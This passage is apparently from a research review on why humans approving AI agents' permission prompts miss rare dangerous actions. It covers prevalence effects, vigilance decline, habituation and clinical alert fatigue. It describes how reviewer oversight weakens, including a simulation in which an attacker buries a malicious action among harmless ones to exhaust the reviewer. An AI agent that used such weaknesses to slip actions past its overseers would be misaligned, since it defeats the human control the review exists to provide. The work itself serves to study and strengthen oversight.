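Fleck and Mitroff suspected that, after hundreds of arrays without a tool, observers were pressing "no tool" before they had finished recognizing one. So they let ten other observers reverse their previous answer by pressing Escape during the next array.

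Before corrections, these observers missed 8%, 19% and 27% of tools at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%, much like the group that could not correct. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. About 94% of the corrections turned a miss into a hit, so observers knew about many of their mistakes. The other group's response times fit this too. Their answers leading up to a miss were about a quarter of a second faster than those leading up to a hit, and these observers slowed down after a miss even though nobody had told them about it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect the miss rate when people can correct themselves.

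That conclusion was too strong for an experiment with ten people who each saw 20 tools in the rarest condition. The rise from 4% to 10% may be chance, but it may equally be a real effect that the experiment was too small to establish. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe stated their finding in the title of their 2009 reply, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Miss rates had also stayed fairly high when Wolfe and colleagues tried to slow people down by penalizing very fast answers.

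A later experiment on driving shows the limits of the haste explanation. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashboard camera clips, each a third of a second long, and asked whether the clip contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. One group of 16 missed 18.2% of hazards when half of the clips contained one and 39.7% when 4% did. Another 16 people, who were asked after every answer whether they wanted to change it, missed 18.0% and 34.1%. The chance to correct answers removed little of the effect, and early stopping can't explain much of the remainder, because the clip ended after a third of a second whatever the viewer did. Most of the rise in misses must have come from viewers demanding more evidence before they reported a hazard.

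Hasty keypresses probably account for many misses when the target is easy to recognize and people answer every second or two. The median volunteer in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues spent 16 seconds on an ordinary permission prompt, and at that pace people are less likely to press a key before they have finished deciding. A programmer who clicks "Yes" every few seconds works at a pace closer to that of the tool search. But a correction key would help that programmer only if the system briefly delayed the action, because otherwise the agent may have deleted the file before the programmer notices the mistake.

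### How many rare targets should a reviewer miss?

Missing rare targets is partly rational. When almost nothing in the queue is dangerous, a slightly odd-looking command is probably harmless, so refusing it would probably be a mistake. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how far a reviewer should take this reasoning.

Suppose a staged action looks wrong to degree x. Let T(x) and H(x) be the heights of the two bell curves at that point, for targets and for harmless actions, and let p be the prevalence. The expected cost of approving is then proportional to p × T(x) × the cost of a miss. The expected cost of refusing is proportional to (1 − p) × H(x) × the cost of a false alarm. Refusing is the cheaper choice when T(x)/H(x) is greater than

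β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

So β is how many times more typical of a target than of a harmless action the evidence must be before refusal pays. If the two curves are normal with equal spread, and x is measured from the neutral point where they cross, then the natural logarithm of T(x)/H(x) equals d′ × x. The best cut-off is therefore

c = ln β / d′

The ideal reviewer misses every target that falls below this cut-off. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the results are as follows.

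| Prevalence | Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | β | c | Ideal miss rate | Ideal false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

In the third row, a reviewer who pays full attention and makes no reasoning mistakes still lets nine in ten targets through. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 of them targets, this reviewer makes about 95 errors, nearly all of them misses. The neutral criterion would cut the misses to 16 but refuse about 1,570 harmless actions. It is a much worse choice if the two errors are equally harmful, but the best one available if a miss is 99 times as harmful, as in the last row.

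The 86% miss rate that Anthropic observed need not come from testers clicking without reading. If a tester expected one dangerous command in fifty prompts, had a d′ of 2 and gave both errors equal weight, the ideal miss rate would be 83%. Nobody knows what the testers expected or how they weighed the errors, so this calculation doesn't show that they were reasoning well.

The costs in the formula are the reviewer's own, and they may differ from the operator's. For a programmer who set an agent to work, a refusal delays the work immediately, while a bad approval may do no harm until much later, and the harm may fall on someone else. The programmer may well see a miss as no worse than a false alarm, while the company that owns the database would consider it thousands of times worse. People respond to such incentives to some extent. Hadjipanayi and colleagues found that rewarding people for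 finding targets reduced the prevalence effect.

People move their criterion less than the formula's ideal. In the road experiment, c rose from 0.24 to 0.99 as the share of clips with hazards fell from 50% to 4%, a shift of 0.75. Given their sensitivity, the ideal shift was about 1.3. The ideal shift doesn't depend on how bad misses and false alarms are, as long as that is the same at both prevalences. In the tool search, the shift was 0.78 and the ideal was about 1.0. An ideal viewer who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would have missed about half of the rare road hazards, while people missed 39.7%.

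By this standard, people are less affected by rarity than they should be, and asking them to reason better about probabilities might make them miss more. Misses are so serious that they call for a much lower criterion than the frequencies alone suggest, but people don't seem able to lower it just because someone asks. In a further experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues told half of the participants about the prevalence effect and asked them to look out for the rare hazards, but this made no reliable difference. Across both groups, participants missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%, though each person saw only five hazards in the rarer condition.

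### When rarity makes people more suspicious

Some experiments have found the reverse. Levari and colleagues (2018) had people sort colored patches into blue and purple. As blue patches became rarer, participants began to call ambiguous patches blue that they would have called purple before. The researchers named this prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who behaved this way would start to refuse borderline actions as dangerous ones became rarer, so false alarms would rise, whereas the prevalence effect predicts they would fall.

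Whether people widen or narrow a rare category depends largely on feedback. In sorting tasks run by Lyu and colleagues (2021), people widened the rare category when nobody told them whether they were right, and narrowed it when they learned the answer each time. The usual explanation is that someone who has said "purple" thirty times in a row without feedback begins to wonder whether they have missed some blues, while someone who is told "correct" each time learns that blue is rare.

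Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found much the same in a search for a letter T among Ls. With feedback after every answer, 106 participants missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. Another 98 participants searched without feedback. Their miss rate showed no reliable change, but they gave more false alarms when targets were rare. Kosovicheva and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback with their road clips, each in a separate group of 16.

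| Feedback after each answer | Missed at 50% prevalence | Missed at 4% prevalence | c at 50% | c at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, every time | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Without feedback, the prevalence effect was no longer detectable, but people did not become more inclined to report a target either. Caruso and colleagues say that studies of driving hazards and cancerous blood cells have found similar results. In realistic searches, then, removing feedback seems to stop the drift toward "no target" without reversing it. Across 28 of the 29 publications in the combined analysis, feedback after every answer was associated with a larger shift in the criterion, although the interval for the difference was wide and barely excluded zero.

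The tool search seems not to fit this pattern, because its observers missed 31% of the rarest tools without receiving any feedback. Fleck and Mitroff told them before each set whether targets would be frequent or rare. But Kosovicheva and colleagues also told their participants that hazards would be rare, so a warning alone is probably not enough to explain the misses. The type of error may better explain the difference between the studies. Most of the extra misses in the tool search were hasty keypresses, which repetition alone can produce. The misses in the road clips came from a stricter standard of evidence, which people seem to learn from being told that they were right.

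### Which pattern would an approval queue produce?

A permission prompt stays on the screen until the reviewer answers it, so it is more like a mammogram or an X-rayed bag than like the brief signals in classic studies of watchkeeping. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction for medical screening. Because the reviewer decides when to answer, they can stop reading early or answer too fast.

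Nobody grades the reviewer's answers in an approval queue, but the reviewer still gets feedback, unlike participants in the experiments that gave none. When a reviewer approves a command, the agent carries on and usually gets the work done, which feels like confirmation. Refusing a harmless command soon leads to a stalled task or a complaint from whoever was waiting for it. Only misses tend to go unnoticed. If an approved command deletes the wrong branch, nobody may look for that branch until the next month. Kosovicheva and colleagues make a similar point about drivers, who mostly learn that they did not need to brake.

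This kind of queue gives reviewers most of the signals that raised the criterion in the experiments, but it doesn't report missed targets. In the experiments, reports of misses went with a smaller shift. No group in the road experiment heard "correct" after everything except a false alarm, so we can only guess how far such feedback would shift the criterion. The shift could plausibly be larger than with feedback on every answer, which revealed misses.

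Usage figures are also evidence against widespread suspicion, since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Even if every refusal were mistaken, they would be refusing only about 3% of harmless actions, so their idea of what counts as dangerous can't have expanded much. Other reviewers might behave differently, such as a security team that audits an agent's actions, rarely learns how its decisions turned out and feels that it should be finding something. Its position is much like that of the people who sorted patches without feedback.

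The danger for ordinary users can be roughly estimated from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Half of the actions in it were unsafe, and volunteers who saw a short description had a d′ of 1.26 and a criterion of 0.75. If unsafe actions had been as rare as the hazards in the 4% condition, and the volunteers' criterion had risen by 0.75 as it did for the road clips, their miss rate would have risen from 55% to about 81%. This estimate could be much too high or too low, because the shift in criterion comes from a different task in which people received feedback on every answer.

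## Does detection fall as a reviewer works through the queue?

People miss rare targets from the first minute of a task, and they may miss more as they continue. When people watch for infrequent signals, they usually detect fewer over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This could explain why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But most of the evidence for the decrement comes from tasks that differ from an approval queue, and several other processes could produce the same fall in refusals.

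### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay noticed fewer signs of German submarines as their watch went on, despite their training and motivation. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory in 1948. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer that moved around a dial in single steps and had to report an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 review. In many later experiments, accuracy stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the drop came in the first 15.

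Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, present results from three laboratories where a signal came about every two minutes. In one, detection fell from about 85% of signals at the start to about 75% by the end. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

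### Does it matter how fast the items come?

The event rate is the number of items, both signals and harmless events, that appear per minute. At high event rates, people detect fewer signals, and their performance tends to fall more steeply over time. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, this effect remained when experimenters added signals in proportion to harmless events, so it is not due only to signals becoming rarer.

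See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 conditions from 42 studies to study when sensitivity declines during a watch. Klein and Feltmate report that it fell in the vast majority of conditions. The average loss was 0.73 standard deviations and the median was 0.55. The meta-analysis estimated by regression that whether a faster display made the loss worse depended on the task.

| What marks the target | All the evidence is on display | The observer compares the item with something remembered |
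|---|---|---|
| A physical feature, such as brightness | Slightly smaller loss at fast rates | Loss grows from near 0 to about 1.0 |
| A symbol, such as a digit | Loss grows from near 0 to about 0.5 | Slightly smaller loss at fast rates |

Permission prompts consist of symbols, so the bottom row applies. When prompts arrive slowly, sensitivity should hardly fall if each prompt contains everything the reviewer needs, but a slow pace does not prevent a decline if the reviewer has to remember what the user asked for twenty minutes ago.

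Approval queues are slow by laboratory standards. The example queue delivers 200 items a day, or one every 2.4 minutes over eight hours. Even a programmer who answers a prompt every ten seconds sees only six a minute, near the bottom of the regression's range of five to sixty. Specialists who read screening mammograms get through about two women's images a minute on average, in batches of 30 to 50 women, according to the protocol for a British trial, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. High event rates are therefore unlikely to cause much of any fall in detection, except when a reviewer clears a backlog quickly.

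### What gets worse?

A person may detect fewer targets because their sensitivity has fallen, because their criterion has become stricter, or because they have lapses, moments when they are not paying attention and answer without regard to the item. Psychologists have argued about the first two explanations since 1963, when two teams applied signal detection theory to watchkeeping and reached opposite conclusions.

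Lapses make the argument harder to settle because they resemble both of the other changes. A reviewer who catches 84% of targets and wrongly refuses 16% of harmless actions has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If this reviewer later approves 30% of items without looking and judges the rest as well as before, the hit rate falls to 59% and the false-alarm rate to 11%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.44 and a c of 0.50, as if the reviewer had become both less able to recognize targets and more reluctant to refuse.

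Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue that watching uses up limited mental resources. People report more distress and less engagement after such tasks, and ultrasound shows changes in brain blood flow linked to the fall in performance. This is good evidence against the older idea that watching is restful and people simply doze off. But neither stress ratings nor blood-flow readings can show whether people have become worse at recognizing targets or just less inclined to report them.

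Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many apparent losses of sensitivity result from how it is calculated. Most watchkeeping tasks produce hardly any false alarms, and a rate near zero has little room to fall. If an observer's sensitivity (d′) stays at 4 while the response criterion (c) rises from 0.5 to 1, the hit rate drops from 93% to 84% and the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. With only 100 harmless items in each period, an analyst may well count no false alarms in either and so use the same corrected rate for both. The calculated d′ then falls by about half a unit, even though the observer's true sensitivity has not changed.

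To test this, they had people watch a stream of words and report any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, the stream also contained occasional lures, names of creatures without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets. Lures draw more false alarms than words for household objects. When the researchers included all responses, sensitivity appeared to fall, but when they compared only targets with lures, just the shift in criterion remained.

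Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) objected that neither the task nor the analysis was suited to separating the two changes. Two of them later helped repeat the word task with 130 people in a laboratory. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) reports that the results matched the original when the team used nonparametric and corrected measures. Klein and Feltmate accept that false alarms near zero can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but they don't think this justifies concluding that sensitivity never falls.

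A better method is to vary how obvious the target is. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, plotted how often people reported a target against signal strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because an inattentive person misses even the most obvious targets. They compared the first and last blocks for 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

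Later research casts doubt on the loss of sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a similar experiment in which 356 people judged the distance between two small marks at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity. As the task went on, participants adopted a stricter criterion and had more lapses, but the researchers found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalyzed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

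Two experiments from one laboratory suggest that how people must respond affects whether their sensitivity (d′) falls over time. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people were asked to respond only when an image stayed on the screen longer than usual. Over time, d′ fell and their response criterion (c) rose. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), people had to call every image short or long, much as a reviewer must approve or refuse every action. Again c rose, but d′ showed no reliable change. A missing response now indicated a lapse, whereas in the earlier design it would have counted as a judgment that no target was there. Lapses also became more common, but they did not drive the rise in c.

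A reviewer late in a session can therefore probably still recognize a bad command when looking for one. Clearer prompts should help throughout the session, but they address a different problem from the one that seems to grow with time.

### A prompt that waits for an answer

A person who looked away from the Clock Test for a second could miss the double step for good, but a permission prompt waits for an answer. Donald Broadbent, who reviewed the early research in 1971, concluded that detection does not decline when signals last. This is reassuring about reviewers who look away, since they delay the agent but miss nothing. The dangerous lapses are those in which the reviewer keeps clicking without paying attention, and making the prompt wait does not prevent them.

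The material matters too. Most watchkeeping experiments use lights, tones or shapes, while a reviewer has to work out what text means. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley told participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and had to judge whether together they indicated malicious activity, as one display in five did. Among the 180 people in the analysis, the hit rate fell by one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.6. The estimated share of lapses rose from 5% to 7%, but people also judged the numbers more precisely, which partly offset the added lapses.

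This result suggests that detection doesn't fall steeply in every task that involves reading and judgment, although 12 minutes is much shorter than a working day. It also came from a machine-paced display, where a lapse has worse consequences than it would in an approval queue.

Users who watch an agent and interrupt it, as experienced Claude Code users tend to do, are closer to the radar observers, because they have to notice a bad step while the log scrolls past. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025), people monitored 8 to 20 gray disks that kept fading in and out, and reported any that stayed faint for too long. They did worse when such events were less likely (25% rather than 75%), so rarity matters in continuous watching as well. The experiment did not test whether performance declined over time. Watching instead of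 answering prompts may spare a user hundreds of clicks, but it may also put them in the situation where the vigilance decrement is best established.

Rarity and fading vigilance are also separate problems. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* notes that when people search for two kinds of target at once, lower vigilance can't fully explain why they miss more of the rarer kind, because they must be equally alert for both. Even a fresh reviewer would therefore still miss more of the rarer items.

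### Tired, habituated, trusting or hurried?

At least four processes could make a reviewer approve more as the queue goes on. Tiredness reduces the effort the reviewer can put into each item. Habituation weakens the response to something that keeps recurring without consequence, so the reviewer notices the fiftieth identical box less than the first. The reviewer can also learn to trust the agent after seeing it propose a series of harmless actions. Finally, a reviewer who wants to finish may hurry more as the deadline approaches.

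A log of approvals would look much the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change one thing late in a session and see whether reviewers go back to refusing more of the bad actions.

| Cause | A break | A new look for the prompt | A different agent | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Recovery | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Habituation | Some recovery | Recovery | Little change if prompts look the same | Little change |
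| Learned trust | Little change | Little change | Recovery | Little change |
| Hurry | No recovery, perhaps worse | Little change | Little change | Recovery |

The break is the least informative of these tests because it should help with both tiredness and habituation. Mackworth's telephone call is more informative because taking a call is hardly a rest, and exhaustion alone doesn't easily explain the recovery afterward.

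In the test that changes the prompt, the new prompt must look different without explaining the action any better, or the experimenter will be measuring the value of the explanation. To test a change of agent, it would be best to tell reviewers that an unfamiliar agent has taken over but keep the proposed actions the same, since a real replacement might propose worse ones. Hurry should depend on how much work remains, so two reviewers who have each answered 50 prompts should differ if one has five left and the other has 100.

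Learned trust may be entirely reasonable. In 1978 the psychologist A. Craig analyzed 30 published studies and concluded that much of the vigilance decrement comes from people expecting too many signals at first and then adjusting. A reviewer could do the same. Suppose a reviewer starts out expecting one bad command in 20, and holds this belief about as firmly as someone who has seen 20 prompts. After 50 harmless prompts, the expectation falls to one in 70. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 should then raise c by about 0.64, according to the formula for the ideal criterion. That would cut a refusal rate of 17% to between 5% and 6%, close to the fall among Anthropic's testers. The starting belief is invented, so the match doesn't show what the testers were thinking, but a fall of that size could happen without fatigue.

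The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the agent had produced its output. Some also recalled paying less attention without noticing it at the time, which would fit habituation or tiredness better than a deliberate choice.

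*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) uses records of people reviewing code from AI agents to try to distinguish some of these explanations. Over time, reviewers approved more and left 28% fewer inline comments, and those whose approval rose most tended to reduce their comments most (correlation −0.56). The paper favors habituation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely.

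That argument is weak because a count of comments does not show whether a reviewer found nothing or did not look. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would find less to comment on, however hard they looked. People also usually check a trusted colleague's work less closely, which can be a sensible use of time. According to the study itself, some of the reduced effort may be rational.

### Overload and desensitization in the clinic

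Clinicians who prescribe through electronic records receive thousands of automated warnings, so their responses are useful for testing explanations of this kind. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two of them. The first is overload, in which clinicians have too much to sort through, much of it uninformative. The second is desensitization, or habituation, in which they respond less to a particular alert the longer it has been in use.

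The study covered three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, 93 of them physicians and 19 nurse practitioners. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions or allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

The results for reminders partly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% interval 18% to 40%). It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

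Neither figure necessarily means that clinicians were overwhelmed. The median was 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician has time to act on only a fixed number of them, adding one more would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, because 3.2 is 24% less than 4.2. That drop is within the interval. A clinician who had good reason to dismiss a reminder the first time may also have the same reason when it repeats. Clinicians overrode 88% of later instances when they had overridden the first, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

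Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, and after adjustment the link with repeats could have been due to chance. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these alerts, so the rate had little room to fall. The clearest difference was between professions. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts at 4.6 times the rate of physicians, although the interval was wide (1.7 to 12). Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may defer to the system because they have less training in pharmacology.

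The study found no evidence of desensitization, but its test was small. It covered 46 clinicians and only the six new reminders that had enough data, and it included no drug alerts. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for just one of the six, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because fewer patients still needed the vaccine later in the season. More than 90 kinds of reminder were in use each year, so clinicians may have stopped paying much attention to reminders in general before these six arrived. The study also used monthly averages, which could not show a decline within a single shift.

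In an earlier randomized study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The alerts in that study asked physicians to consider patients for a clinical trial. Their response rate started much higher than the rates for most of the reminders in New York, so it had more room to fall.

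## Do notices that need no decision make real decisions harder to catch?

Nobody appears to have varied the share of notices in an AI approval queue and counted the bad actions reviewers let through. Anthropic changed the text of one prompt per session but not the number of notices around it, and Hossain and colleagues gave their volunteers 12 decisions and no notices.

Yan came closest to testing this. Some participants answered a prompt for every action the agent took, while others first wrote a policy that settled some actions in advance. The first group approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. The policy writers approved 67% of the ones they were still asked about, so fewer prompts were associated with worse review. But the policies had probably already stopped the actions these participants most objected to, and Yan draws no causal conclusion. Also, the prompts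 that the policies removed were decisions, not notices.

The case against notices is therefore an inference from other settings. Notices could make decisions a smaller share of the queue, make items arrive faster, teach reviewers an automatic response that carries over to real decisions, or bury decisions under other items. These effects occur under different conditions, and some approval queues meet very few of them.

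### Notices that make targets rarer

The notices lower the prevalence in the example queue from 10% to 1%. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, that raises the ideal miss rate from 54% to 90%. Over fifty days, this reviewer would catch about 10 of the 100 targets in the mixed queue and 46 without the notices.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer can't tell notices from decisions at a glance. A reviewer who immediately sees that a line reports a finished task has no reason to treat it as evidence that the next deletion is harmless, so the relevant prevalence for that reviewer is 10% with or without notices. If only some of the notices look like decisions, the result falls between these two cases.

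| Notices that look like decision items | Prevalence among items that look like decisions | Ideal miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 180 | 10% | 54% |
| 20 of 180 | 5% | 68% |
| 80 of 180 | 2% | 83% |
| 180 of 180 | 1% | 90% |

The miss rate rises fastest with the first few lookalike notices. The first 20 add 14 percentage points, and the next 160 add another 22.

A permission prompt in Claude Code is hard to mistake for a notice, because it stops the session. Notices could more plausibly hide decisions in a list of one-line summaries, where "Deploy to staging" could be either a request or a report. This fits the finding by Son, Park and Hyun that one search affects another only when the items look similar. But their participants searched pictures, and nobody has checked how quickly reviewers can sort lines of text from an agent.

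### More items in the same day

The 180 notices raise the pace of the example queue from one item every 24 minutes to one every 2.4 minutes. Both rates are far below the five or more items a minute in the experiments that linked faster displays to a steeper loss of sensitivity. A person supervising ten such agents would receive about four items a minute, which is close to that range. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, raises the concern that oversight of systems with many agents could saturate faster than people can intervene.

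For a single agent, the time notices take is probably a bigger problem than their pace. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care physicians did after opening alerts that did not interrupt their work. When they did not open the patient's record next, the alert stayed on the screen for 26 seconds on average, though they may have been doing something else for part of that time. At that rate, 180 notices a day would take 78 minutes. A message that a task has finished needs much less reading than a medical alert, and at two seconds each, the notices would take six minutes.

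Notices could also tire the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set limit of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. In one simulation, the limit was 25 reviews and an attacker hid a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got through 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent 26%.

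The harmless actions in Turan's simulation all needed an answer, so it doesn't cover notices. Its results for the example queue depend heavily on how tiring a notice is. If a notice tires the reviewer as much as a decision does, reliability reaches the floor at the 65th item, and the reviewer catches about 38% of targets spread evenly through the day. If notices don't tire the reviewer at all, the 20 decision items never exceed the capacity, and the reviewer catches every target.

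The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the simulation can't narrow it down. Turan assumed the shape of the decline rather than measuring it in people, and says the result calls for a human study.

### A habit learned on notices

The best experimental evidence against notices comes from web browsers. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people used to ordinary notifications would respond less carefully to a new security warning. Habituation to one stimulus can carry over to similar ones, an effect researchers call generalization.

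The researchers recruited 600 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants had ten seconds to classify each picture of Batman as a drawing or a photograph, and believed that mistakes would reduce their bonus. After each picture, a notification showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. The researchers designed this notification to look like the box in which the Firefox browser asks for permission to use a person's location.

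Each participant saw one of four security messages, which resembled the score notification to different degrees. The message appeared at random either after the first picture, when the participant had seen no notifications, or after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14. The percentages below are calculated from the published odds, and each cell had about 60 people.

| Security message | Resemblance to the notification | Clicked through, seen first | Clicked through, after 14 notifications | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
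|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Closest | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20 to 5.62) |
| Install browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89 to 4.24) |
| Save a program file | Low | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14 to 7.34) |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Low | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18 to 1.92) |

After only a few minutes of dismissing score reports, people were much more likely to click through the message that looked most like a score report. The researchers assigned the timing at random, so differences between careful and hasty people can't easily explain this result, though they might explain the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers.

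Fatigue is an unlikely explanation too. Another group saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message, and responded about as quickly after 14 notifications as at the start. Response times to the location request, by contrast, fell from about 4.2 seconds to 3.1. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. Learning where to click would still be a form of carry-over, though a different one from failing to notice the message.

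The evidence that resemblance matters is less consistent. Click-through increased more for the location request than for the macro message. The ratio of their odds ratios is about 4.4, but the 95% interval is wide, from 1.1 to 18. People who saw the extension warning late were also much more likely to say they hadn't noticed it than people who saw either of the less similar messages late. The other measures fit less well. Responses to the program-file message also became faster, by about half a second, although the paper reports this as no change. The researchers took faster mouse movement as a sign of reduced attention, but it sped up more for the two dissimilar messages than for the two similar ones.

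In a later article with the same main title, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) report two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment. They conclude that making warnings look different, or requiring a different kind of response, reduces carry-over. They also argue that carry-over happens unconsciously and may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification. If so, a reviewer could know that a prompt needed a decision and still give it the quick click learned on notices. Recognizing notices at a glance would protect this reviewer from dilution but not from carry-over.

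The score notifications were particularly effective at teaching a habit because they appeared in the same kind of box and participants had to click to continue. An agent system that makes people press "OK" after every finished task is much closer to the experiment than one whose notices scroll past in a log, where reviewers don't practice clicking.

Reviewers also develop the habit of automatic approval from harmless decision items, probably more than from notices, because these items look the same as the ones they need to catch and get the same "Yes". In the example queue, the reviewer approves 18 harmless decision items a day and would still do so without the notices. Removing notices could therefore prevent only the habituation that notices add, and no study has measured how much that is.

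### Decisions buried in a clinical inbox

Clinicians' inboxes have long mixed informational messages with abnormal test results. Murphy and colleagues (2016) counted the messages in six months of electronic logs from three large practices in Texas. The health technology publication Healthcare Innovation reports that primary care physicians received an average of 77 notifications per full working day, of which 15.5 (20%) concerned test results. NEJM Journal Watch reports that specialists received 29. The remaining 80% of primary care notifications were not all routine notices, since they included requests for prescription refills, which need a decision.

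Murphy and colleagues took their message counts from logs, but they estimated the often-quoted 67 minutes a day spent on these messages by applying a time of 52 seconds per message from earlier research. Their physicians may have been faster. In later logs from New England, reported in *Trends in Electronic Health Record Inbox Messaging During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, primary care physicians received about 46 messages a day and spent about 25 minutes in the inbox, or 33 seconds per message. These measurements don't show how many results physicians missed.

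Evidence on missed results is mostly self-reported. Singh and colleagues (2013) surveyed primary care practitioners in the US Department of Veterans Affairs about alerts in electronic health records (EHRs), and 2,590 of the 5,001 they invited responded. The figures here come from I.M. Matters' *‘Information overload’ may cause missed EHR alerts* (2013). Respondents reported a median of 63 alerts a day, and 69.6% said they received more than they could manage effectively. Almost 30% said they had missed an abnormal result in the past year and that this had delayed a patient's care. "You can easily miss one or two, because the signal gets buried," Singh told Fox News.

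About 34% of practitioners who felt they had too many alerts to manage reported such a miss, compared with about 19% of the others (odds ratio 2.20, 95% interval 1.37 to 3.52). But the number of alerts that respondents said they received was unrelated to the misses they reported, which suggests that volume alone did not cause the misses.

Several explanations could reconcile the two findings. People may estimate their daily alerts so poorly that a real relationship disappears. Whether sixty alerts are manageable may also depend on how much support a clinician has. Practitioners who found the software easy to use reported fewer misses, and those who worried about handing alerts over to a colleague reported more, so working conditions seem to matter. The causation could also run the other way, since a person who has missed a result may be quicker to call the inbox unmanageable. Singh and colleagues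 cautioned that reducing the number of alerts might not be enough.

Smaller studies report the same complaint but don't resolve this difficulty. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* describes VA focus groups with 44 participants, in which providers said that many of their alerts had nothing to do with abnormal results and seemed unnecessary. In *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, 11 of 25 hospital pediatricians said they had missed a result in the past year, and these 11 were more likely than the others to say there were too many alerts. Another 11 weren't sure whether they had missed one, so a survey can establish little about errors that people may never discover.

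Incident investigations don't rely on respondents' memory the way surveys do. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* analyzed VA investigations into delayed diagnoses. One clinician who was covering for a colleague received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. Another worked through several test results at once, overlooked a positive stool test and did not order the follow-up colonoscopy. In a third case, a clinician treated a request for action as a notice, signing off a note that asked for a correction to an order without making the correction.

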